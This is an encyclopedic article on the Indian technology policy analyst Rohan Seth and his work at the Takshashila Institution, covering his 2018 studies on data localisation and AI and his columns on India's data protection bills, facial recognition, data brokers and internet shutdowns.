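# Rohan Seth: career and writing of a technology policy analyst at the Takshashila Institution

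## Education, career and role at the Takshashila Institution

Rohan Seth is an Indian policy analyst who has written on data protection, state surveillance, technology companies and artificial intelligence. He had joined the Takshashila Institution, a think tank and public policy school in Bangalore, by mid-2019 and seems to have stayed until at least early 2022. He managed its course on technology and policy for part of that time. Most of his known writing dates from 2018 to 2020.

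Seth shares his name with a better-known software engineer, formerly at Google, who founded the audio chat app Clubhouse with Paul Davison in 2020. The two are easy to confuse because the analyst was writing about technology platforms around the time Clubhouse was being built.

### Education and early career

Most of what is known about Seth's life before Takshashila comes from *Rohan Seth*, a short, undated staff profile that survives on an old copy of the institution's website. Takshashila described him there as a "former scholar" of the Department of Politics and International Relations at the University of Westminster, in London, without giving a degree or year. He also holds a master's in public policy from University College London.

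The two earlier jobs on his profile had little to do with technology policy. In one of them, he led a social enterprise in Rwanda that supplied solar chargers. Takshashila says this work helped extend the country's grid, which is probably loose wording, because solar chargers give power to people the grid does not reach. The profile does not include the enterprise's name or any dates.

Before joining Takshashila, Seth also worked in the Division of Health and Family Welfare at NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. His projects there dealt with nursing education reform and geriatric care. It is unclear whether he held this job before or after his work in Rwanda.

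His background was in politics and general public policy rather than law or computing. Two studies from 2018 that he co-authored are the first sign of a turn towards technology. One was on data localisation, a legal requirement to store or process data in the country where it was collected, and the other was on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows.

### What Takshashila does

The Takshashila Institution researches and teaches public policy. On its commentary page, it lists its research fields as advanced biology, high-tech geopolitics, strategic studies, Indo-Pacific studies and economic policy. High-tech geopolitics concerns how states compete over technologies such as semiconductors.

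Takshashila's staff write working papers, discussion documents, issue briefs, book chapters and "policy advisories", judging by the deputy director's publication list in Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane*. Some of the advisories comment on government proposals. One advisory responded to a draft policy on battery swapping from NITI Aayog, Seth's former employer, and another went to a parliamentary committee examining the science budget.

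Staff also write newspaper columns and record podcasts for a general audience, and most of Seth's known work for Takshashila is of this kind. In a column of a few hundred words, he can argue a position but has little room for the evidence that a working paper would include.

The teaching side offers a 12-week certificate, a 48-week postgraduate programme and shorter courses. Takshashila counts more than 10,000 alumni.

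### Arrival in Bangalore

Seth's starting date has to be inferred from *All Things Policy*, a weekday podcast on which Takshashila's researchers discuss current events. He appears in its episode descriptions from the summer of 2019. The older descriptions on the podcast site Epicon are undated, but they run in order and most refer to the news, so their dates can be estimated.

His earliest appearance there was in an episode about an offer by Huawei, the Chinese telecom company, to sell India equipment without back doors. It came shortly after an episode on Iran's shooting down of an American drone on 20 June 2019, and just before one on the visit to India later that month by Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state. Seth was therefore at Takshashila by late June 2019. He may have arrived earlier, since new staff do not necessarily appear on air immediately.

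In a second episode, Aditya Ramanathan, a colleague, asked Seth, Prachi Misra and Utkarsh Narain about moving to Bangalore to work on policy there instead of in Delhi. The episode probably dates from the second half of August 2019, because it followed discussions of the prime minister's Independence Day speech of 15 August and preceded one on a transfer of central bank reserves that the bank approved on 26 August. Seth most likely left NITI Aayog, which has its offices in New Delhi, moved to Bangalore and joined Takshashila within a fairly short period, though no source gives the dates of each step.

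### Analyst and course manager

Seth had at least two roles. Notes under his columns, including a 2020 column on the video-conferencing company Zoom, describe him as a technology policy analyst or sometimes simply a policy analyst. An episode description dated 20 December 2019, from the Takshashila Institution's *All Things Policy*, lists the members of the "Tech Team" as Seth, Narain and Prateek Waghre.

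The staff page lists Seth in a different job, as manager of the Graduate Certificate in Public Policy in technology and policy. It is unclear when he took this on or whether he also taught on the course. Badri (2021) posted *Rahul Matthan*, a profile of a lawyer and former fellow of the institution's Technology & Policy Research Programme, on the same old site on 27 September 2021. Seth's own profile may well date from around then, but this is weak evidence.

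The course is for working professionals, and anyone with an undergraduate degree may apply. Takshashila Institution's *Graduate Certificate in Public Policy* describes the version that ran from September to November 2026. Students attended online classes on Saturdays, spent seven to ten hours a week on the course, and paid ₹42,000 plus tax. They also met near Bangalore for a three-day workshop, where they had to research a hard policy problem and defend a position on it. Recent groups have worked on AI governance, semiconductor strategy and genetically modified crops.

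The first five weeks cover policy analysis, economic reasoning and writing for the media. The remaining seven turn to technology, in four modules:

- Politics and policy in the AI age deals with the spread of AI through the economy and its effect on national power.
- Responsible strategy teaches students to anticipate how a society will react to a technology, and includes ethics.
- Information economics explains why digital markets tend to concentrate around a few firms. Two of its main ideas are network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it, and switching costs, which make it expensive or tiresome to leave.
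- High-tech geopolitics looks at the state of India's technology sector and at the contest between states over critical technologies.

Seth's students probably followed a somewhat different syllabus. The AI module in particular looks like a recent addition, or at least a recent rewrite.

### Colleagues and subjects on the podcast

*All Things Policy* is the best evidence of whom Seth worked with. His most frequent partners on it in 2019 included Manoj Kewalramani, who studies China; Anirudh Kanisetti, a regular host; and Ramanathan, who works on military technology and outer space. He also appeared with the economist Anupam Manur and with Shambhavi Naik, who leads the institution's work on advanced biology. All but Kanisetti were on the course's faculty in 2026.

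Most of his early episodes concerned the power of large technology companies and what governments might do about it. He, Kewalramani and Kanisetti discussed the Huawei offer and how India should treat its citizens' data. In July 2019, he, Kanisetti and Manur discussed France's new tax on Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, and whether India could copy it. In September, Ramanathan and Kanisetti asked him about Libra, the digital currency Facebook had announced that June, and how much power it would give the company.

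The Libra episode grew out of an opinion piece Seth had written for the American outlet OZY. An August episode grew out of a piece in the Indian outlet ThePrint, in which he argued that people should use their data as a bargaining chip with technology companies. Ramanathan and Kewalramani debated the idea with him.

He also took part in *Reading the Economist*, a regular series in which staff discussed the magazine's latest issue. The subjects ranged well beyond technology. One episode, with Kewalramani and Naik, covered the role of private corporations, student numbers at British universities and the habits of leopard seals. Another, with Kewalramani and Sankalp Gurjar, covered the Syrian government, military uses of AI and the legacy of Robert Mugabe.

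By December 2019 he was appearing mainly with the rest of the technology team, and on Indian policy. Three episodes came out within a week:

- On 18 December he, Waghre and Narain discussed the Personal Data Protection Bill (the 2019 Bill), a draft privacy law that had reached Parliament a week before. They looked at what it meant for linking social media accounts to Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, and at what the proposed regulator would do.
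- On 20 December the three turned to cybersecurity. The government had asked for suggestions for a new national strategy, and they went over the shortcomings of the 2013 policy.
- On 23 December Seth led a review of the year in Indian technology policy, including facial recognition and misinformation.

Seth pursued the same interests in two later episodes, and he hosted both, whereas in the summer of 2019 he had mostly been a guest. On 28 January, in *Understanding China's Approach to Regulating Tech Algorithms* (2022), he questioned Kewalramani and Sapni G Krishna about new Chinese rules for the algorithms in apps. On 22 February, in an episode of Takshashila Institution's *All Things Policy* (2022), he discussed India's app bans with Waghre and Krishna, along with the government's use of emergency powers under its 2021 rules for online platforms. The episode's description includes a call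 for the government to meet a higher burden of proof when it invokes these powers.

### Departure

The February 2022 episode is the last firm evidence that Seth was at Takshashila. He gave up the course at some point after that. Takshashila Institution's *Bharath Reddy* describes Reddy as the course's programme manager, a former telecom software designer and a graduate of the course. Takshashila Institution's *Anwesha Sen* names Sen as Reddy's assistant. Seth was not on the faculty list for the autumn 2026 class.

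There is no reliable public account of when he left or what he did next. The old staff page still describes him in the present tense because nobody took it down.

### A short timeline of Indian privacy law

Much of Seth's writing is about a privacy law that India was still drafting at the time and never passed in the form he knew.

- **August 2017.** Nine judges of the Supreme Court held unanimously, in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, that the constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. The case began as a challenge to Aadhaar. The right has limits: the state may restrict it by law, for a legitimate purpose and in proportion to that purpose.

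- **July 2018.** A committee under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, delivered a draft data protection law. It included a localisation requirement, which soon became a matter of foreign policy too. Burman (2019), writing as a researcher at the think tank Carnegie India, noted that the issue had become a key part of trade talks with the United States, and argued for examining whether localisation would achieve its aims at all.

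- **December 2019.** The government introduced the 2019 Bill in Parliament, which sent it to a joint committee of both houses. The Bill set out duties for "data fiduciaries", Indian law's term for bodies that decide why and how personal data is processed. It would also have created a Data Protection Authority to enforce them.

- **December 2021 to August 2022.** The joint committee proposed 81 amendments and wanted the law to cover non-personal data as well, meaning any data that is not about an identifiable person, such as company financials. In August 2022 the government withdrew the Bill and promised a new one.

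- **August 2023.** Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (the 2023 Act), a shorter law built on a fresh draft from November 2022. It has a Data Protection Board with narrower powers in place of the Authority. By the count of Carnegie India, in a podcast episode with Matthan, three earlier drafts had gone out for public consultation.

- **November 2025.** The government issued the rules that put the 2023 Act into effect. The Board came first. The original schedule gave companies 18 months to prepare for most of their duties, which put the deadline in May 2027.

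## The 2018 studies on data localisation and artificial intelligence

Seth's staff profile at the Takshashila Institution lists two studies by subject, without titles, publisher or dates. Both appear to be publications of The Dialogue, a think tank founded in 2017. An author's note reportedly names him on the first, *Data Localisation in a Globalised World: An Indian Perspective*, from November 2018. The second appears to be a December 2018 working paper, "Intersection of Artificial Intelligence with Cross-Border Data Flow and Privacy", but only the close match of subject links him to it.

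Neither paper's author list is confirmed. The abstract and contents list of The Dialogue's *Data Localisation in a Globalised World* (2018) credit only the organisation. The news agency PTI did not name the second paper's authors either in its article *Cross-border Data Flows Fundamental for AI Growth in India* (2018). The article's long list of people at the launch includes Harsh Bajpai of The Dialogue but not Seth. Nobody outside the project can tell which parts Seth wrote.

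Kazim Rizvi, The Dialogue's founding director, spoke publicly for both studies. He had worked in the office of the politician Jay Panda and then on energy communications at the British High Commission in New Delhi, according to Crayon Data's *In conversation with Kazim Rizvi on AI, privacy and cross-border data flows* (2018).

### Why India wanted data kept at home

By the time the first study came out, India already had several localisation rules and was considering much broader ones. *Data localisation in India* (Bailey and Parsheera, 2018) described these rules and proposals that autumn for the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, a research institute in New Delhi. In April the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had ordered payment companies to store their transaction data only in India from 15 October. In July the Srikrishna committee proposed a draft law that would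 have required companies to keep at least one live copy of all personal data in India. Companies would also have had to store and process "critical" personal data only in India, and the government would later define which data counted as critical.

Police access was the most pressing reason. Indian investigators often want messages held by an American company, but American law requires a US warrant before the company can hand over their content. India therefore has to ask through a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which two governments help each other gather evidence. India had such treaties with only 39 countries. A request takes ten months on average, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *How Would Data Localization Benefit India?* (2021). The treaties cover only criminal cases, so a regulator cannot use them for routine checks.

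The government also hoped to help domestic industry. Data centres would bring investment, and Indian firms might gain ground on foreign ones. The Srikrishna committee extended this reasoning to AI, arguing that India should have data processed on its own infrastructure because the technology depends on data.

Security was the remaining concern. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, had disclosed how widely the United States and its allies collected data abroad. Supporters of localisation thought storing data in India would make foreign spying harder and Indian privacy law easier to enforce.

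### The Dialogue's case against a blanket mandate

The Dialogue argued that forced localisation would be expensive and that other policies would serve the government's aims better. *Data localisation may hit GDP, ease of doing business ranking, says report* (Sharma, 2018) gave the main estimates, which were a loss of nearly one percentage point of GDP in the short and medium term and a cost to the average worker of up to 11% of monthly salary. Start-ups would suffer most, because they could no longer rent cheaper cloud storage abroad.

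These numbers almost certainly come from a 2014 study by the European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank. As Bailey and Parsheera report, ECIPE estimated that economy-wide localisation would cut Indian GDP by 0.8% and domestic investment by 1.4%, with a loss per worker equal to 11% of an average month's salary.

The salary figure makes sense as a loss of 11% of one month's salary, or about 1% of a year's, but not as a pay cut of 11% every month. ThePrint gives ECIPE's estimate of the total welfare loss as between $3.1 billion and $14.5 billion. Spread over an Indian workforce of a little under 500 million, even the higher sum is only about $30 per worker.

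The loss ECIPE estimated also cannot be attributed to localisation alone, because its model included the cost of other legal duties, such as obtaining consent and notifying people of security breaches. Some of the loss therefore comes from ordinary privacy law, which The Dialogue wanted India to strengthen.

The study argued that putting all data in one place makes it a better target, and that institutions normally spread their risk by storing data around the world. This is a sound objection to the central bank's rule for payments and the proposed rule for critical data. It is a much weaker objection to the committee's general rule, under which companies would have to keep a copy in India but could keep others elsewhere. An extra copy can even improve security. Bailey and Parsheera mention the shipping company Maersk, which recovered its systems after the NotPetya malware attack only because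 a data centre in Ghana held an undamaged copy. They also note that more storage sites give attackers more points of entry, and conclude that a company's technical precautions matter more than where its servers are.

Forced relocation could still weaken those precautions. Tech Policy Press points out that foreign companies may have little incentive to rebuild in India the protection they have at home.

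Speakers at the launch questioned whether moving servers to India would solve the problem of police access. Meenu Chandra, a technology lawyer, warned that a company could face conflicting orders from India and from its home government. Avik Sarkar of NITI Aayog, giving his personal view, said that India could not really access data unless the company and its funders were also in India. Ananth Padmanabhan of the Centre for Policy Research asked how many security cases had depended on a server being abroad, though he accepted that there might be good reasons to improve police access.

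The Dialogue's own alternatives were milder. Rizvi said he did not oppose localisation as such, only the way the government was going about it. He wanted India to:

- attract data centres with incentives instead of compelling companies to build them;
- negotiate access to evidence with other countries, one at a time;
- bring its privacy law up to international standards.

According to Sharma, the report has twelve chapters. The last two are a "Sectoral Analysis" and a "Content and Thematic Analysis", which suggests that The Dialogue examined particular industries and also sorted documents or opinions by theme. The report's abstract does not give the sectors, the number of texts or the coding method, and the press coverage gives no results from either analysis. The only published figures are economic ones taken from other sources.

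### The argument of the AI paper

The second study also favoured open data flows, this time for AI. The Dialogue released it at a conference in New Delhi in mid-December 2018 and planned a final version for January. Rizvi's interview with Crayon Data gives the fullest account of the reasoning.

He started from the premise that AI systems find patterns in large data sets, and do so better when the data are varied. These data often come from many countries. A company that operates in ten markets needs data from all ten to understand its whole business, and the sensors in a network of connected devices may be in several countries. The computing power may also be abroad. Rizvi concluded that India could not lead in AI unless data could move freely in and out of the country.

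His main example does not support this very well. He said IBM's Watson would have to sift through some 20 million cancer research papers to diagnose a rare cancer. Published papers are not personal data, and the Srikrishna draft would not have stopped them from crossing borders. Fraud detection, which Bailey and Parsheera discuss, is a better example, because a bank may have to compare a customer's payments across several countries to spot an unusual one. Even there, a rule requiring only a local copy would add cost and complexity but still let the data leave. A rule requiring exclusive local storage would block the analysis.

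The other half of the argument was about privacy. Rizvi conceded that the more data an AI system processes, the harder it becomes to keep people anonymous, and that anonymising data might eventually be pointless. He was still unwilling to restrict the data, because a system with incomplete data may give biased results. If developers remove race and gender from the data, they may also be unable to check whether the system treats groups differently.

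His answer was "privacy by design", which means building protection into a system from the start. PTI summarised the paper as applying it at every stage from the privacy notice to processing and storage. In practice that would involve:

- **Notice and choice.** Companies would explain in plain English what they collect, and let people choose how it is used and shared.
- **Retention.** They would keep data only for as long as a legitimate business purpose required.
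- **Processing.** Engineers would use techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one person's record changes the results much, and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stay encrypted.
- **Certification.** Outside bodies would award privacy seals to companies that complied.

### Whether open flows and privacy fit together

The two demands are partly compatible. Homomorphic encryption is the clearest example, since a company could send data abroad for analysis without the foreign computer being able to read it. But it is slow, and the noise added in differential privacy reduces accuracy to some extent. Rizvi presented privacy as an aid to AI and said little about these drawbacks.

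Some of his recommendations also conflict. He wanted companies to delete data they no longer need, but warned that limits on retention would interfere with assessing and overseeing AI. Both positions are reasonable, but reconciling them requires deciding how long an auditor may need the records. There is a similar conflict in his position on notices. He admitted that very few people read or understand them, and shorter, plainer notices would be of limited help when a person cannot foresee what a system will infer from the data.

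Enforcement is a harder problem, because privacy by design places duties on companies, and an Indian regulator may struggle to enforce them against a company whose staff and servers are abroad. The European Union deals with this by attaching conditions to data transfers. One ground for allowing a transfer is that the destination country offers an "adequate level of protection". Rizvi's wish for high privacy standards points towards a similar condition, under which data could leave India only on certain terms.

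AI developers also have less need to move data than the paper assumed. In federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, developers train a model on data where it is already stored and send back only the changes to the model. The technique does not suit every task and can still leak information, but it weakens the argument that data must cross borders because AI needs data from many countries.

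### Defences of localisation and middle positions

The most direct opposition came from IT for Change, an Indian non-profit that works on technology and development. Its *Internet Governance publications* page lists Parminder Jeet Singh as the author of its 2018 brief, *Data Localisation*. According to the summary, the organisation considered localisation often necessary for the rule of law and for building digital industries in developing countries. It placed different kinds of data at different points between free flow and localisation, and did not want every kind kept at home.

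An op-ed in The Hindu that drew on the brief warned that if states leave data unregulated, the strongest companies and governments will rule digital societies by default. A copy survives as Chinmaya IAS's *Bringing data under the rule of law*.

Some evidence supports Singh's position. Bailey and Parsheera accept that companies are more likely to respond to police requests where the state can act against their equipment or staff. When India demanded access to encrypted BlackBerry messages, the phone's maker first refused, then relented and set up a server in Mumbai.

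The industrial argument is weaker. Foreign companies would still own the data on their Indian servers, so a local AI firm would gain no right to use it. Data centres also employ few people once built. Apple's $1 billion data centre in North Carolina created 50 full-time jobs and another 250 in support work. India had more to lose than most countries if others retaliated, because exports made up $126 billion of its $167 billion information technology industry.

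Bailey and Parsheera nevertheless did not go as far as The Dialogue. They thought sweeping localisation premature, and doubted that it would pass the Supreme Court's proportionality test when contracts or conditions on transfers might achieve the same end. But they warned India against signing trade agreements with broad "free flow of data" clauses, which would rule out localisation later. They did not think cost alone was a reason to resist a legal duty. They wanted the government to identify a specific problem, consult on it and then choose the least intrusive remedy. This seems a sounder position than The Dialogue's, given how little evidence existed on either side.

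Three years later, Carnegie Endowment tried to rank the options. Its researchers scored nine designs separately for police access and for economic growth, using these weights:

| Aim | What the researchers scored | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Police access | Speed of access | 50% |
| Police access | Range of data available | 31% |
| Police access | Risk of retaliation against Indian firms | 14% |
| Police access | Risk of losing foreign businesses | 5% |
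| Economic growth | Competitive advantage for Indian firms | 38% |
| Economic growth | Demand for local goods and services | 36% |
| Economic growth | Risk of losing business related to Indian data | 18% |
| Economic growth | Risk of retaliation against Indian firms | 8% |

For police access, light restrictions combined with international agreements scored highest. Strict localisation did not make access faster or wider, because foreign companies still had to obey their home countries' laws. This supports The Dialogue's preference for negotiation. However, keeping free flow and the existing treaties scored lowest.

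The result on growth contradicts The Dialogue. The best design required companies to store data in India but let them process it anywhere. The researchers expected this to raise demand for Indian services and give local firms a slight advantage, as long as most of the money was not spent on imported equipment.

Carnegie and ECIPE disagree partly because they count different things. Gains to Indian producers make up 74% of Carnegie's growth score, while ECIPE tried to estimate the loss to the whole economy, including consumers who pay higher prices. Carnegie's scores also compare designs on the chosen criteria and do not estimate their effect on GDP. The researchers found that localisation did not help at all in preventing foreign surveillance or enforcing privacy law.

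### Industry's part in the studies

Neither the abstract of the first study nor the press reports on both studies name a funder, but companies that stood to gain from open data flows took part in the publicity. Business Standard's *Data Localisation in a Globalised World* (2018) quoted Venkatesh Krishnamoorthy, India manager of BSA, a lobby group for the global software industry, as saying that localisation would raise costs for consumers. He then spoke on a panel at the AI conference, according to BSA's *AI-driven Innovation* (2018). IBM and HP also sent people.

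None of this shows that industry paid for the work. The conference also included Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation and digital rights advocates from Access Now. But Rizvi took part of his argument, a list of six ways data flows help companies, from Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives.

### Current rules on sending data abroad

Indian law has since moved a long way towards open transfers. The 2019 Bill dropped the requirement to store a local copy of all personal data and kept restrictions only for sensitive and critical categories. A 2022 draft allowed transfers only to countries on an approved list. Under the 2023 Act, a company may instead send personal data to any country unless the government has restricted transfers there.

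The 2025 rules also let the government set conditions on making Indians' data available to a foreign state or to bodies under that state's control. The government can also order "significant" data fiduciaries, which it selects for reasons such as the volume and sensitivity of their data, to keep specified kinds of personal data in India. A government committee must first recommend which kinds. Under the original schedule, these provisions take effect in May 2027.

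BSA objected to the second power while the rules were still in draft, but the final rules kept it. In Financial Express' *Data transfer* (2025), Krishnamoorthy said that selective localisation would fragment data transfers and add costs without making data safer. He had made much the same argument alongside The Dialogue a little over six years earlier.

The 2023 Act also does not override older rules for particular industries. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy warns that companies therefore face overlapping and sometimes conflicting duties. For instance, a payment company must still store its transaction data in India, even if the Act would allow it to send the same data abroad.

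## Columns on government power over data, 2019 to 2020

The 2018 studies were mainly about where companies keep Indians' data, but by late 2019 Seth was writing more about how much of it the government could access. Soon after the text of the 2019 Bill came out that December, he told the Deccan Chronicle, a daily newspaper, that it "comes very close to writing a blank cheque to the government", according to Takshashila Institution's *Rohan Seth quoted in Deccan Chronicle on the Personal Data Protection Bill*. He complained that the Bill let the state process data without consent, left official access fairly unchecked and did too little on procedural safeguards.

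Seth certainly wrote two columns on these subjects. He may well have written five more on Takshashila's old website that carry no author's name. Two of the five give the writer's job as policy analyst, and some of the phrasing resembles his. The unsigned columns call internet shutdowns "objectively horrible" and the lack of an opt-out from facial recognition "objectively wrong", while a column Seth signed in the same months calls overstretched attention "objectively bad". This is weak evidence, because his colleagues Waghre and Narain wrote about the same subjects, and no newspaper byline confirms that he wrote any of the five.

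Most of the dates below are estimates from events that the columns mention.

| Subject | Newspaper | Probable date | Author named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Deccan Chronicle | July to early November 2019 | No |
| Pegasus and encryption | Unknown | November or December 2019 | No |
| Cybersecurity policy | Unknown | November or December 2019 | No |
| Data brokers | Deccan Chronicle | Early December 2019 | Yes |
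| The Data Protection Authority | Unknown | Mid-December 2019 | No |
| Internet shutdowns | Deccan Chronicle | Around 1 January 2020 | No |
| The 2019 Bill and state access | Deccan Herald | Shortly before 14 January 2020 | Yes |

### Data brokers

A data broker collects personal information from public websites or buys it from companies, then cleans, combines and sells it. Seth argued in the Takshashila Institution's *Personal Data Protection Bill has its flaws* that data brokers received too little attention in the draft law. He was probably working from the Srikrishna committee's 2018 draft, since he wrote that nobody yet knew what the final version would look like.

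Seth accepted that the draft's general categories, such as data fiduciary, might cover data brokers. But its rules on breaches dealt with unauthorised disclosure, and a broker's sales are legal. A broker can ask a client to keep a list secure and not resell it, but has no practical way to make sure the client complies. He imagined lists of convicted rapists, alcoholics or shops selling beef becoming public. The last would be particularly dangerous in India, where vigilantes have attacked people they suspected of trading in beef.

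Seth thought localisation would not help, because a broker in India could sell the same list just as freely unless the law imposed specific duties on brokers.

Seth expected Parliament to leave the problem of data brokers to the Data Protection Authority, and he considered two options for the regulator. It could punish a broker after a breach, but by then the data would have spread, and the threat of punishment would encourage brokers to hide any link to the leak. It could also make every broker register, but some would then move abroad and keep doing business in India.

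The first objection is sound, though it is a reason to add audits and record-keeping to the penalties. The second is weaker because the Srikrishna draft also covered foreign companies that profiled people in India. A broker could not escape the law just by moving abroad, even if collecting a fine would be harder. Seth did not recommend a third option.

The 2023 Act has no separate rules for brokers either. It excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, one of the brokers' main sources. A later column in Mint, a business newspaper, warned that criminals could use brokers' profiles for phishing, fraud and identity theft.

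### State access under the 2019 Bill

Seth's longest signed piece on the Bill appeared just before the electronics and IT ministry was due to brief the joint parliamentary committee on 14 January 2020. In Takshashila Institution's *Why we need protection from the Data Protection Bill*, he identified several ways in which the Bill favoured the state:

- The government could process personal data without consent for certain functions, including any service or benefit it provided.
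- It could demand non-personal or anonymised data from companies, to target services or make "evidence-based" policy.
- It could exempt any of its own agencies from the law.

The first power has a practical justification, since a welfare office needs records to decide who qualifies. *Personal Data Protection Bill 2019*, a summary by PRS Legislative Research, a non-profit that briefs Indian legislators, lists medical emergencies and legal proceedings among the other exceptions to consent. Seth objected to how broadly the Bill worded these powers. He thought officials could describe almost anything as evidence-based policy.

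The exemption for agencies was the most serious of the three. The Centre for Internet and Society's *An Annotated Version of the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019* noted that the clause did not specify the procedure an exempted agency had to follow, and left safeguards and oversight to later rules. The Supreme Court's proportionality test is hard to apply to a power whose limits are not yet written. Carnegie India's *Will India’s Proposed Data Protection Law Protect Privacy and Promote Growth?* (2020) also warned that the exemption could dilute privacy.

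Seth credited the Bill with two checks. The government had to consult the Authority before demanding non-personal data, though he thought this might be redundant because the government would choose the Authority's members. The Authority also had to specify how companies should hand over information and which of its officers could ask for it, a check that limits the Authority but not ministries.

The Takshashila Institution's unsigned *Data Protection Bill, an unfinished piece of work* discusses the appointments in more detail. The government would appoint the Authority's chairperson and six members on the recommendation of three civil servants: the cabinet secretary and the secretaries for legal affairs and for electronics and IT. Neither the courts nor Parliament would have a part in the selection. The day after the government introduced the Bill, Pahwa (2019) noted in *Power over privacy*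 that an earlier draft had put a judge on the selection committee.

The same column took up a complaint by Shashi Tharoor, an opposition politician. He objected that the government was bypassing the standing committee on information technology, according to The Federal's *Sending Data Protection Bill to joint panel sets dangerous precedent, says Tharoor* (2019). The writer concluded that a committee dominated by the ruling party would examine the law and people chosen by the executive would enforce it.

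Seth wanted specialists in technology, law and privacy on the Authority instead of senior or retired bureaucrats. The Bill already required at least ten years' relevant expertise, so its bigger weakness was the Authority's limited independence, because even an expert may hesitate to rule against the government that appointed them.

The unsigned column praised the Bill's treatment of children. The Bill required some companies that handled children's data to check ages and obtain a guardian's consent, and barred them from profiling under-18s or targeting advertisements at them. The writer expected Facebook, which admits users from the age of 13, to resist.

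### The regulator and exemptions in the 2023 Act

The government still appoints the regulator. Under *Section 19 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023), reproduced by Indian Kanoon, it chooses the chairperson and all other members of the Data Protection Board and decides how many there are. Under the 2025 rules, the committee that searches for a chairperson includes the same three civil servants as in 2019, plus two outside experts. People can at least appeal the Board's decisions to a tribunal.

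The state still does not need people's consent to use their data for much of what it does. PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* gives permits, licences, benefits and services as examples.

Seth had predicted that the blank cheque might get "blanker" as Parliament deliberated, and on exemptions he was right. The 2019 clause provided for later rules to set safeguards and oversight for exempted agencies. The 2023 Act lets the government exempt a state body by notification, on grounds such as security and public order, without providing for such rules. Human Rights Watch's *India Data Protection Bill Fosters State Surveillance* (2022) had already criticized the 2022 draft for lacking independent oversight, and said its vague grounds for exemption failed the standard in *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 privacy judgment. Seth had placed his hopes in that judgment and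 expected the courts to measure the state's actions against it for years.

He did better on non-personal data, as the 2023 Act covers only digital personal data and drops the power to demand other data from companies. The Act keeps the ban on tracking children and targeting advertisements at them, although the government can make exceptions.

### Facial recognition

In mid-2019 the National Crime Records Bureau, a central government agency that supports the police, invited bids to build a national facial recognition system. The column on it in the Takshashila Institution's *Commentary* starts with the government's case that the system would modernise the police, help them identify criminals and let forces in different states share information. The writer could also imagine schools using similar software to take attendance.

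Seth's first objection was that nobody could opt out. This has limited force when police are looking for suspects, since they do not normally ask suspects for permission, but it is much stronger when the database also includes people who are not suspected of anything. His better argument was that police should have to pass some legal check and explain why they want a person's facial data.

The column also warned that people who trusted the current government with their facial data might not trust a later one. China had used facial recognition to profile and suppress minorities, and in December 2018 India's home ministry had authorised ten agencies to intercept data on any computer. The column added that algorithms might repeat existing biases, but cited no tests of accuracy. Amnesty International's *Facial Recognition Can Amplify Discriminatory Policing and Threaten the Right to Protest*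 argues that even a system that works can worsen discrimination against groups such as Muslims, Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy) and Adivasis (indigenous peoples).

Seth also worried about data leaks. In the Takshashila Institution's *Rohan Seth quoted in the Deccan Chronicle*, he responded to the sale of data from about 500,000 bank cards on the dark web. He said Indian organisations had left supposedly protected pages open to Google searches, and mentioned reports of people carrying Aadhaar data on hard disks.

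Seth was too trusting when he assumed that the government did not plan to sell personal data. The Caravan reported in *With the data-protection bill in limbo* that the transport ministry had already sold about 250 million vehicle registrations and 150 million driving licence records to 87 companies and 32 government agencies. Khera (2026) finds similar enthusiasm for making money from public data in the government's Economic Survey for 2018–19.

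India soon had examples of some of the dangers the column described. Delhi police reportedly scanned the crowd at a rally held by the prime minister in December 2019 and compared faces with pictures taken at protests, according to The Wire's *We Need to Ban Facial Recognition Altogether, Not Just Regulate Its Use*. In March 2020, Amit Shah, the home minister, told Parliament that the government had used facial recognition software to find people involved in that year's Delhi riots. Nachiappan (2020), in *AI and Facial Recognition in India*, called the admission stunning. But supporters of the technology have this sort of case in mind, since the police were investigating serious violence.

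Facial recognition has since spread beyond riot investigations. The Wire's *‘Pandora’s Box of Privacy Issues’* reported that at least 12 Delhi government schools had installed it or were installing it. In Hyderabad, a police command centre was designed to process data from up to 600,000 cameras at once, according to Amnesty International's *Facial Recognition Threatens Your Human Rights*.

The law has not kept up with facial recognition. *Deployment of Facial Recognition Technology for State Surveillance and Monitoring*, by the digital rights group SFLC.in, describes police and other agencies using the technology without a governing law or an oversight body. A 2022 law lets police take photographs and other biometric records from people they arrest, but does not set general rules for scanning crowds. The 2023 Act exempts much of the processing that police do to prevent or investigate crime,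 and the November 2025 rules left that exemption in place. Mint's *The right to privacy* (2025), published when the rules came out, questioned whether India had acted too late.

### Internet shutdowns

Seth wrote the shutdown column almost 150 days after 5 August 2019, when the government revoked Kashmir's autonomy and cut off its internet. Seth compared this with Hong Kong, where officials had considered blocking websites only after weeks of protests. Blocking websites still leaves people some way to reach their families.

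The economic argument relied on a report by the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations, a think tank:

| Type of shutdown, 2012–2017 | Hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile internet only | 12,600 | $2.37 billion |
| Mobile and fixed-line | 3,700 | $678.4 million |
| Total | 16,315 | About $3 billion |

The total averages roughly $185,000 an hour. The column also quoted the mobile operators' trade association, which put the cost at ₹24.5 million an hour, or about $345,000 at the time. Operators alone are unlikely to lose more than the whole economy, so the two figures must describe shutdowns of different sizes or use different methods. Three billion dollars over six years is only about 0.02% of India's GDP in that period, so the national cost was small, but the burden on a region could be severe. DW reported that Kashmiris, including journalists, travelled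 100 kilometres or more to reach internet kiosks.

The column's more original claim is that shutdowns prolong themselves. It runs as follows:

1. Governments usually cut the internet in places that are already unstable.
2. People there record violence on their phones but cannot post it.
3. The recordings pile up for as long as the shutdown lasts.
4. Officials expect a flood of damaging material once they restore access, so they have more reason to wait.

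The first two steps are plausible and fit what happened in Kashmir. The last is a guess about officials' motives, and the writer gave no documents or testimony to support it. Assam, the column's other example, counts against that guess, because mobile internet returned there in December 2019 after about ten days, following a court order.

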